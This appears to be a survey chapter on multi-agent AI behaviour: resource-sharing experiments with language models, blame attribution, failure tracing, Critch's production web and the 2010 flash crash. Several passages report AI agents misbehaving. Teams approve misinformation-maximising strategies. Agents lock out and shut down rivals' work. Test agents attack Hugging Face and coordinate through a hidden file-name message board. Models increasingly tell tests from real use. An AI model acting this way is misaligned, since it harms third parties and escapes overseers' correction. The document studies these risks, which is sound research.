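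A separate copy of one model ran each household. Its instructions were to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted. They warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but didn't ask for cooperation. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's past choices, and they didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds. They could avoid drawing on the reserve by switching off some of their demand. Any demand that the reserve couldn't meet came from the grid. For the benchmarks, the researchers scored each household by

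$$u_i = -\left(f_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i\right),$$

where $f_i$ is the energy it takes from the grid and $c_i$ the demand it switches off.

The table gives the *reserve gap*, the average amount by which the reserve fell below half its capacity, as a share of that level. Rounds in which the reserve stayed above half capacity count as zero. The planner's gap at a discount factor of 0.95 was zero in every row.

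| Fastest regrowth (kWh a day) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Self-interested benchmark, $\gamma = 0.95$ | Self-interested benchmark, $\gamma = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 11.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10.00 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

In the last row, 29 of the 30 groups nearly emptied the reserve. If we ignore wear on the equipment, a group could have kept the reserve half full by switching off $11 - 9.17 \approx 1.8$ kWh a night out of 40, giving up only 0.9 points. An empty reserve doesn't regrow unless somebody contributes to it, and the group loses 11 points every night by taking the missing 11 kWh from the grid.

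Self-interested agents who care enough about later rounds would therefore limit what they take from the reserve. The computed agents do this at a discount factor of 0.95, but at 0.90 they drain the reserve much as the language models did. The language-model groups' failure looks like short-sightedness rather than the equilibrium of patient, selfish agents.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern, and they don't claim that the models have a discount factor. There are two more reasons to be careful about calling the agents short-sighted. First, an agent that doesn't know how long a run will last may reasonably expect it to end soon, and expecting a 10% chance of ending after each round has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.90. Second, the benchmark is an approximate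 equilibrium among simple policies that never change during a run, and the game may have other equilibria, including one in which everybody drains the reserve because everybody else does. Letting one copy of the model control all four households, as Perolat and colleagues did with a single agent in their orchard, would help distinguish poor planning from poor coordination.

In the scarcest condition, Gemini's gap fell from 0.46 to 0.10 when the researchers increased its reasoning effort. The other two models showed no clear change.

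### Strategies written in advance

Asking a model for a decision in every round is slow and expensive, so most experiments use small groups. Willis and colleagues instead had models write their strategies in advance. A model described in words how it would play one of three games, then turned the description into a program. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) each wrote 512 programs for every combination of game and attitude ("collective" or "selfish"), for a total of 9,216. The programs take almost no compute to run, so the researchers could simulate groups of up to 256. A developer could also read such a program before anyone uses it. The drawback is that a program can't revise its strategy if a situation arises that it wasn't written to handle.

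Two of the three games were the public goods game and the shared resource game from earlier. In the third, the *collective-risk dilemma*, each player can keep 1 or give it up, and everybody receives 2 if at least half the players give theirs up.

The researchers first mixed collective and selfish programs written by the same model. In the shared resource game, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four whatever the mixture. But in groups of 64, even an all-collective Gemini group achieved only half of the possible welfare, while all-collective Claude and GPT groups did well at every size. Someone who tested only groups of four would have chosen the wrong model for a large deployment. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups were the most robust and kept good welfare even when every program was selfish. All-selfish GPT groups did almost as badly as the rules allow.

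They then let 512 users imitate one another by the copying rule described earlier. The table gives the share of users who ended up with a collective assistant and the group's welfare on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
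| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In small groups, some collective users happen to meet only each other and do very well, which gives others a reason to copy them. This is much rarer in a group of 64. Group size also changes the payoffs. In the public goods game, a contributed token returns 0.5 to its owner in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Part of the decline therefore comes from a stronger temptation not to contribute, and would appear with any players who respond to payoffs. The size of the effect also depends on how strongly users favour better-paid choices, although larger groups remained riskier at the other settings Willis and colleagues tried.

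### Teams that share a goal

The agents in these games have competing interests. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead studied teams whose members all work for the same client. They gave 12 business tasks to a single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 and to teams of copies of it. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a proposal, for example to raise a regional bank's profits. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In the other two, programmers had to build software. One task was to build a news recommender to attract as many views as possible, and the other was to build a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

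A language model graded each proposal twice, once as a business plan and once against the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude's behaviour. Teams wrote better business plans than single agents but followed the principles less closely, scoring 2.92 points lower on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal counts as a perfect score for behaviour. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27. The graders might have been rewarding cautious language, so the researchers asked people to rate 74 proposals by the consequences of carrying them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated single agents' proposals 0.72 and teams' proposals 0.38. The single agent's instructions also listed the team's roles and asked it to imagine their discussions, so role-playing alone is less likely to explain the difference.

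Transcripts suggest two explanations. First, managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and concerns that nobody wrote into a task tended to be overlooked. An agent working on financial projections or web searches added its part without considering the ethics of the whole proposal, whereas a single agent worked on the whole problem. Second, in the news task, most single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while teams mostly used a language model without them.

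The other explanation is that agents who noticed a problem couldn't get the rest to act on it. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague did, although it had written a more balanced method. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and signed off without looking for conflicts with their own work. This may be why simple remedies that relied on review didn't close the gap.

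Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different structures, and the gap between single agents and teams didn't depend strongly on how the agents were organised. The choice of model mattered far more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the consultancy gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap in the sepsis task almost disappeared. In the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. Claude Sonnet 4 had a large gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams were less effective than single agents.

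Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic tasks in which a model follows its developer's principles when working alone but not in a team. They don't claim that this happens with every model or that they measured ethics more broadly. The human raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and the researchers chose tasks in which profit and principle conflict, so the results don't measure the gap in ordinary office work. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites this study among others as evidence that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of these studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

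### What instructions can and can't change

If an agent's instructions help to cause over-use, better instructions might prevent it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with five agents that share a server with 20 units of computing power. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 units per round. If the requests add up to a total $X$ above 20, an agent that requested $x$ gets only

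$$x\left(\frac{20}{X}\right)^2.$$

These rules make a five-player prisoner's dilemma for agents that care only about their own share. If the other four request 4 each, an agent gets 4 by requesting 4 and $8 \times (20/24)^2 \approx 5.6$ by requesting 8. If the others request 8 each, it gets 1.2 by requesting 4 and 2 by requesting 8. Requesting the maximum is the best response in every case, so in equilibrium each agent gets 2 units, although all of them could have had 4.

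Huang and colleagues told every agent to do its own task well and to keep the group within the limit, and varied only which goal, if either, had priority. Agents wasted less when the limit came first, or when neither goal had priority, than when their own task came first. No version eliminated over-use, and some agents kept their requests high despite receiving a report of the losses after each round. When the limit came first, the payoffs no longer explain these high requests, since the five agents could each have requested an equal share of 4. The experiment was small, with three runs of five rounds for each version.

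In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, a single word in the prompt had a large effect. The programs Claude wrote cooperated in 68% of possible situations when the prompt used a word such as "altruistic" or "collective", and in 8% when it used one such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". A forecast for real assistants therefore depends on what their users will tell them to do, which none of these experiments measured.

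### Groups that cooperate

Some groups cooperate reliably, but that doesn't show that they understand the situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games of a ten-round collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool each round. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability $p$. Each player expects to keep $40(1-p)$ if nobody contributes, and keeps 20 for certain if everyone contributes 20. Contributing is therefore better for the group only if $p$ is above 1/2.

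In the next table, the first column of contributions comes from the ordinary prompt. The others come from a prompt with more neutral wording and a statement that only the player's own final payoff matters. Each group consisted of six copies of one model.

| Model | No risk, ordinary prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
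| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the ordinary prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, which costs the contributor and helps nobody. The same number contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Neutral wording alone changed little, so the stated goal accounts for most of the difference between the first two columns. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain contributions at 10% risk, but not at zero risk. When the researchers asked separately which plan would pay more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, yet their contributions barely changed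 with the risk.

Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

A habit of contributing an equal share works well among copies of the same model but fails easily when the group includes a different model. Gemini's groups reached the target in every game. When one Qwen copy replaced one of the six Gemini copies, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and an exact equal split leaves no margin for a shortfall. Cross-play exposes the same weakness in agents trained by trial and error.

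Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation among users of these models. At moderate and high risk, a population of six favoured Qwen, which contributed least, and one of 30 favoured Gemini, so the larger population was more cooperative. This does not contradict the result of Willis and colleagues, because they enlarged the groups, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and enlarged the population around them. Within a group, whoever contributes less always earns more, so cooperative players can spread only if others compare them with members of less successful groups, which is impossible when the population is a single group.

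Newer models sometimes cooperate after a bad start. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model had to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. The copies locked one another out and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and the agents often removed their hostile code and asked a person to decide. Some of those truces came only after one agent had locked out the rest, so testers need to measure the harm done during a run as well as the final result.

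### Evidence from agents in use

Most of these results come from small, inexpensive models or from models that have since been replaced. Claude Opus 4.1 dates from August 2025, and the energy reserve and coded strategy tests used cheaper models sold for high-volume use. Opus 4.5 came out only three months after Opus 4.1 and closed most of the gap in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings, so exact figures can quickly go out of date. Newer models still need testing in groups, since Mythos 5 did worse in groups of four than alone.

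There is much less evidence from deployed systems. Willis and colleagues mention one case, in which crawlers competed to download training data for language models from small code-hosting websites. Their combined traffic resembled a deliberate attack and took some sites offline. A website's capacity is a common-pool resource, and no crawler operator benefits when the site goes down.

The crawler case shows that automated systems can overload a shared resource outside a laboratory, but it is weak evidence of how language models make decisions, because a crawler can be an ordinary program that follows fixed rules. One careless crawler might also overload a small site, so traffic records for each operator would be needed to tell whether several were responsible. Anthropic saw a similar pattern under controlled conditions when it asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity.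 With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

Anderson describes three recent security incidents that involved several agents. Two of the incidents arose during testing. In one, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face and coordinated through a message board hidden in file names. One agent cited "peers doing it" in its written reasoning as a reason to continue. This suggests that the group made individual behaviour worse, but Anderson notes that agents who found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Nobody has published a matching run in which the same agents worked without the message board. In the third incident, hackers used a team of Claude agents for espionage, so the people in charge intended the harm.

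Field evidence is scarce for AI risks in general, not only for those from groups of agents. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that evidence on these risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A group of agents that shares a resource carefully in an experiment may therefore not do so once deployed.

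## Tracing an unintended outcome to its causes

The usual way to find the cause of a bad outcome is the *counterfactual test*, under which an action caused the outcome if the outcome wouldn't have occurred without it. This works for a driver who runs a red light, but it often fails for groups. When all four users of the shared resource grab in every round, the stock collapses. It would still have collapsed if only one of them had shown restraint, so by this test none of them caused it.

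Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a simpler failure. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. The definition of causation they use, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, lets the analyst hold other facts at their actual values. If the analyst holds fixed that Billy didn't throw, the bottle doesn't break without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause.

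### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. An agent's *degree of responsibility* is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the agent's own choice decisive. In an election won 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. In one won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The shared resource survives if no more than one of its four users grabs. When all four grab, two others would have to switch before any one user's choice became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/3. The eleven voters' responsibilities add up to almost 2, so these numbers aren't shares of a whole.

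Responsibility depends on the facts, while blame also depends on what the agent could have known. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner, only one of them with a live bullet. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if none of them knows who has the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

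Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the cost of acting differently. For an action $a$ and an alternative $a'$, the degree of blame is

$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N},$$

where $\delta$ is how much likelier the outcome was under $a$ than under $a'$ (or zero if it wasn't likelier), $c$ is the cost of an action, and $N$ sets how far cost counts as an excuse. The agent's overall blame is the highest value for any alternative. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so $\delta$ is 1 but Bob's blame is low. The probabilities needn't be the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely have expected to get home safely, and the analyst can use the beliefs that the driver ought to have had.

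This definition assigns too little blame to groups. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 people fishing on a lake where the fish die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. A fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine others overfish. If he thinks each of the others has an independent 20% chance of overfishing, the probability that exactly nine will is about 0.17%. The blame of 100 such fishermen adds up to only about 0.17, although together they could easily have saved the fish.

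Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate blame for the group first. They compare what happened with what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and reduce the blame according to how hard coordinating would have been. A group of fishermen has little blame for overfishing if no two of them speak the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines. Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, would also require that the group knew how to prevent the outcome, because a group can't use a plan that none of its members know about.

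### Dividing the blame

Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blame among its members using the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains from cooperation. Suppose that A, B and C draw 4, 3 and 1 units a day more than their allowances from a well. The well runs dry unless they cut this total excess of 8 by at least 5. A and B could have saved the well together, as could A and C, but B and C could have cut only 4. If talking takes no effort, a group has a blame of 1 if it could have saved the well and 0 otherwise.

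We can then add the agents to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and note which agent first makes the group able to save the well.

| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival makes the difference |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Each agent's share is the proportion of orders in which it makes the difference, so A gets 4/6 and B and C get 1/6 each. In general, if $v(S)$ is the blame of group $S$ and there are $n$ agents, agent $i$ gets

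$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

B took three times as much extra water as C but gets the same share, because either of them could have saved the well only with A's help. The Shapley value measures an agent's power to prevent the outcome, which can differ from its contribution to the damage. An agent's share also depends on who can talk to whom. If A and C can communicate only through B, then A and B get 1/2 each and C gets nothing.

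According to a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young, the Shapley value is the only rule that divides all of the group's blame, doesn't depend on the agents' names, and never reduces an agent's share when that agent adds more to the blame of every group it could join. The first condition is open to dispute, because collective blame may not be fully divisible. The philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination and can't be divided among the ingredients.

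A change in one agent's beliefs can reduce the group's blame but increase that agent's share of it. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven votes down a bill that everyone wanted to pass. If one member had thought that lobbying colleagues would be less effective, the group's blame would fall from 0.390 to 0.317, but her share would rise from 0.073 to 0.079 because her vote would have mattered more.

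### Blame for decisions over time

In these examples, each agent makes a single choice. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams that act over many steps and share one reward. In this setting, $v(S)$ is how much the team's return would have risen if the members of group $S$ had switched to their best policies while everyone else kept their existing policies.

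They found that the blame the Shapley value assigns to an agent can rise when the agent makes a better choice. Suppose two hunters, A and B, share everything they catch, which is worth 10 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare, and 4 if they split up. B hunts hare. If A hunts stag, the team gets 4. A could raise this by 2 by switching alone, but could add nothing if B had switched to stag, so A's blame is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1. If A hunts hare, the team gets 6. Neither hunter can improve on that alone, but together they could gain 4, so A's blame is the average of 0 and 4, which is 2, twice as much as when A made the worse choice.

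Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for any method that divides the whole loss among the agents, treats equal agents equally and gives no blame to agents who make no difference. Their alternative, *average participation*, splits what each possible group could have gained equally among the members who make a difference, then averages the results over all groups. In the hunting example, A's blame falls from 1.67 to 0.67 when A makes the better choice. The drawback is that the method leaves some of the loss unassigned.

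They compared the methods on four agents who all made the wrong choice, varying how many would have had to choose differently to fix the outcome. The table shows the total blame each method assigns as a share of the loss, calculated from the definitions. *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for the amount the team could have gained if that agent alone had chosen differently, so it is in effect the counterfactual test.

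| Agents who had to change | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 7% |

An action can also do harm by changing what other agents do later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the effect that passes through later agents' actions from the rest. In the shared resource, one grab in the first round leaves each of the other three users about 0.7 worse off if they all keep showing restraint. If they instead respond by grabbing in the next round, and the first user grabs again, the stock runs out and each of the three ends up with 5.4 instead of 40, so nearly all of the loss comes from the response.

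### Finding the failing agent in a log

Developers of language-model teams usually just want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers define this differently. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) follows a common definition, in which the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead uses the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. If a programmer makes a mistake and a reviewer misses it, the error is the programmer's under the first definition and the reviewer's under the second.

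Current models are better at identifying the agent that caused a failure than the step where it occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on logs of failed runs. On logs averaging nine steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 67% of the time and the right step 51% of the time. On logs averaging 29 steps, it named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. No model found the right step in more than 53% of the short logs or 40% of the long ones.

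*BLADE* checks how each agent used the information it received. In one failed run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the final answer back would lead to both steps, though only the second introduced an error. On 1,228 failed runs from five sets, the method found the faulty step 58% of the time on average. It reached 81% on a set where researchers had inserted the error, but only 31% on natural failures of teams with the same basic design. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, though the sets also differ in other ways.

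When researchers insert an error into a run, they know what caused the failure. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. For natural failures, the answer counted as correct is an expert's opinion, and experts disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three specialists mark the faulty steps in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, all three agreed on only 16%, and 56% had a single vote. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore reasonable answers that one annotator happened not to choose. But even perfect agreement with experts wouldn't show that a step caused the failure.

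Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a log alone can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the run at the relevant step, change only the suspected cause and let the run continue, much as Tran and Yu did with copied markets. They cite an experiment on repeated social dilemmas in which Jiayuan Liu and colleagues replaced nearly all of an 80-round history with records of cooperation, and one model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. Because the model itself hadn't changed, the history it had seen had largely caused its earlier defection.

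A run restored from a saved state can differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random 20% of the time. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but for 20 of the 24 states they differed from the original run because the saved files left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. A researcher who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the error.

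### Agents or rules

A search for the faulty agent can come up empty. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players already give their best response, so neither has made an error to find. The modeller can instead test whether the cause lies in the agents or the rules by changing each separately:

- *Replace the agents and keep the rules.* If very different agents produce the same outcome, their particular characters don't explain it.
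- *Keep the agents and change a rule.* If the outcome disappears, it depended on that rule.

If changing either the agents or the rule prevents the outcome, the outcome needed both, and there is no meaningful way to say what percentage each contributed. If neither change prevents it, the modeller should look at the starting conditions or the agents' shared history. Shared history mattered for the pricing programs, since prices collapsed when researchers paired programs that had trained separately.

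Some earlier experiments already varied both the model and the conditions it acted in, so their effects can be compared. All three models ran down the households' energy reserve when it regrew slowest, and none did when it regrew fast, so scarcity mattered more than which model was used. In the AI organisations, by contrast, the choice of model affected behaviour far more than how the team was organised.

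Whether replacing the agents changes the outcome depends on which replacements the modeller tries. Swapping one selfish player for another in the prisoner's dilemma changes nothing, but two players who each maximise the total payoff will cooperate. A modeller who claims that an outcome occurs "whoever the agents are" therefore needs to state which agents the claim covers. The modeller also has to run the simulation long enough to see how the rules change the mix of agents. If users copy whoever earns most, a population that starts with many cooperative agents may soon have few.

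### Critch's production web

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that some processes reliably lead to the same outcome, largely regardless of which agents carry them out. He called these *robust agent-agnostic processes*. The main example is competitive pressure to produce.

In Critch's story of the "production web", companies adopt software that does the work of managers and eventually of chief executives. The most automated companies negotiate and build faster, so they increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction and utilities. Boards find that regular meetings with their automated chief executive slow the company down, so they tell it to carry on without the meetings. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can stop alone without its company falling behind. Eventually the web can run without people, and it uses up the farmland, drinking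 water and oxygen that people need. Replacing one chief executive wouldn't help, because a slower company would lose its place to a faster one.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that the story makes sense only if the individual systems are already failing their owners. A company that served its shareholders would also automate, trade and invest efficiently, but it would then spend the proceeds on what they wanted. If food and oxygen were running out, its chief executive would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for factories, and would tell the board what was happening in order to get human help. Christiano thought that looking after people would take a tiny share of what such an economy produces. He saw war and a scramble for unclaimed resources as more plausible dangers of competition, which treaties might prevent.

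Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A chief executive can follow the board's instructions closely, including the instruction to stop checking in, and so make many trade-offs that the board would rather avoid. The failure lies in the bargaining among companies. Critch agreed that caring for people would be only a small disadvantage in the long run, but expected it to be a much larger one early on, while companies are racing to automate. Vanessa Kosoy suggested that well-aligned systems could themselves work out how to cooperate.

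Much of this disagreement is about which replacement to imagine. Christiano replaces every chief executive with one that fully serves its owners and predicts a different outcome. Critch replaces them with better but imperfect ones, under the same pressure, and predicts the same outcome. Both predictions could be right. The remaining question is how much restraint slows a company's growth. If companies that reinvest everything grow by 10% a year and those that also look after people grow by 9.9%, the first group is less than 10% larger after a century. If the rates are 50% and 40%, it is about twice as large after ten years. We can't tell from the story which case is closer to the truth, and neither side offered measurements.

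### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down by about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official explanation in a joint report that September. The report focused on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

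At 2:32 p.m., a large investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

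A simple counterfactual suggests that the program was a cause. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, while longer-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more than they bought. Without the program, and with everyone else's trades unchanged, those investors would not have been net sellers. The evidence is limited because the other trades would have changed too. CME, the exchange's owner, objected that the program accounted for less than 9% of volume while it was selling. That is weak evidence against the program's role, because much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

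Academic researchers have put more weight on the rest of the market. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. These traders didn't trigger the fall, though an early version of the paper concluded that their ordinary behaviour made it worse. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that trading had been growing dangerously one-sided for hours, which drove away the firms that normally stand ready to buy. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen pointed to a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps E-mini prices in line with those of an equivalent fund.

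In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the trading records and judged it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They attributed the crash to the large sale and market conditions that day.

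Nobody can rerun that afternoon, but two comparisons approximate the two halves of the test. The same company had earlier sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using manual trading and programs that took account of price, and there was no crash. That suggests a different selling policy would have avoided the crash under the same rules, although traders were unusually nervous on 6 May because of the Greek debt crisis. The second comparison comes from the crash itself. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, even though the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts. The agents were mostly the same, so a brief change in the rules may have been enough to end the fall, unless buyers were about to return anyway.

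## Changing the rules so that the joint outcome is the intended one

The five-second trading halt on 6 May 2010 may have stopped a crash without replacing any of the traders. To change a joint outcome while keeping the same agents, a designer can alter their payoffs, the information they receive, how they learn, what they can promise one another, or who monitors them. Which of these is likely to work depends on what caused the outcome.

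### Tolls

In Pigou's example, where all the drivers crowd onto the narrow road, each driver there would delay the others by half an hour in total at the optimum. Suppose the city charges a toll worth that half-hour. Drivers then move to the wide road until the share $x$ still on the narrow one satisfies

$$x + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1,$$

so half of them stay on the narrow road, and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45.

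The drivers are no better off at first. Those on the wide road still spend an hour, and those on the narrow road spend half an hour plus a toll worth another half-hour. The whole saving goes to the city, which collects an average toll worth a quarter of an hour per driver. If it returns the money in equal shares, everyone gains. The city also has to know how delay rises with traffic, because a toll worth a full hour would empty the narrow road and every trip would take 60 minutes again.

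*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) cites reviews of real road pricing that find its benefits exceed its costs. But most of the benefit comes from people driving less, not from drivers spreading over better routes, so it depends heavily on whether people can take public transport instead. Tolls also deter poorer drivers more than richer ones.

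The calculation for Pigou's roads assumes that no single driver noticeably affects the traffic. With a limited number of drivers, charging each one for the delay they cause still makes the optimum an equilibrium, but there may be others. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that, across all networks, the worst equilibrium with these tolls is worse relative to the optimum than the worst equilibrium without tolls. Drivers who pay for all the delay they cause won't switch routes if that raises the total delay, even if the switch would be the first step towards a much better traffic pattern. The bad cases are networks designed for a particular number of drivers. On a fixed network, these tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows.

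### Paying agents for what they add

Engineers who build the agents can choose the payoffs themselves. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked which private rewards would lead a large group of learning programs to a good result for the whole group. They pointed out that such a designer has more freedom than an antitrust regulator, who can only add penalties to what firms already want. Their best-known answer is the *difference reward*, which pays an agent the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent:

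$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(a_{-i}).$$

The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so an action that raises the group's result raises the agent's reward by the same amount. This helps with the credit assignment problem. In the earlier example of five agents by a river, one cleaned, one picked an apple and three wandered. If either the cleaner or the picker had been missing, the group would have had no apple, so a difference reward gives each of them a reward of 1 and the wanderers nothing. These rewards add up to 2, although the group's reward was only 1. This is harmless for programs, but a firm couldn't pay its staff this way out of its earnings.

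Difference rewards require working out what the group would have achieved without each agent, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere. They can also leave a bad equilibrium in place. In the stag hunt, a hunter who joins a partner hunting stag raises the total catch from 0 to 8, so the hunter's reward is 8 instead of 4. Hunting stag is then the better choice if the partner will do so with a probability above 3/8, down from 3/4. But if the partner hunts hare, hunting stag still earns 0 and hunting hare still earns 3, so both hunting hare remains an equilibrium.

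Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, designs payoffs to make the worst equilibrium as good as possible. For a class of problems in which agents choose among resources, a linear program finds the payoffs that guarantee the largest share of the maximum achievable welfare in that equilibrium.

Under *reward sharing*, each agent gives part of its payoff to the others. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma give away a share $s$. Against a cooperator, cooperating still earns 3, while defecting earns $5(1-s)$. Against a defector, cooperating earns $5s$ and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is therefore the best response to either action once $s$ exceeds 40%.

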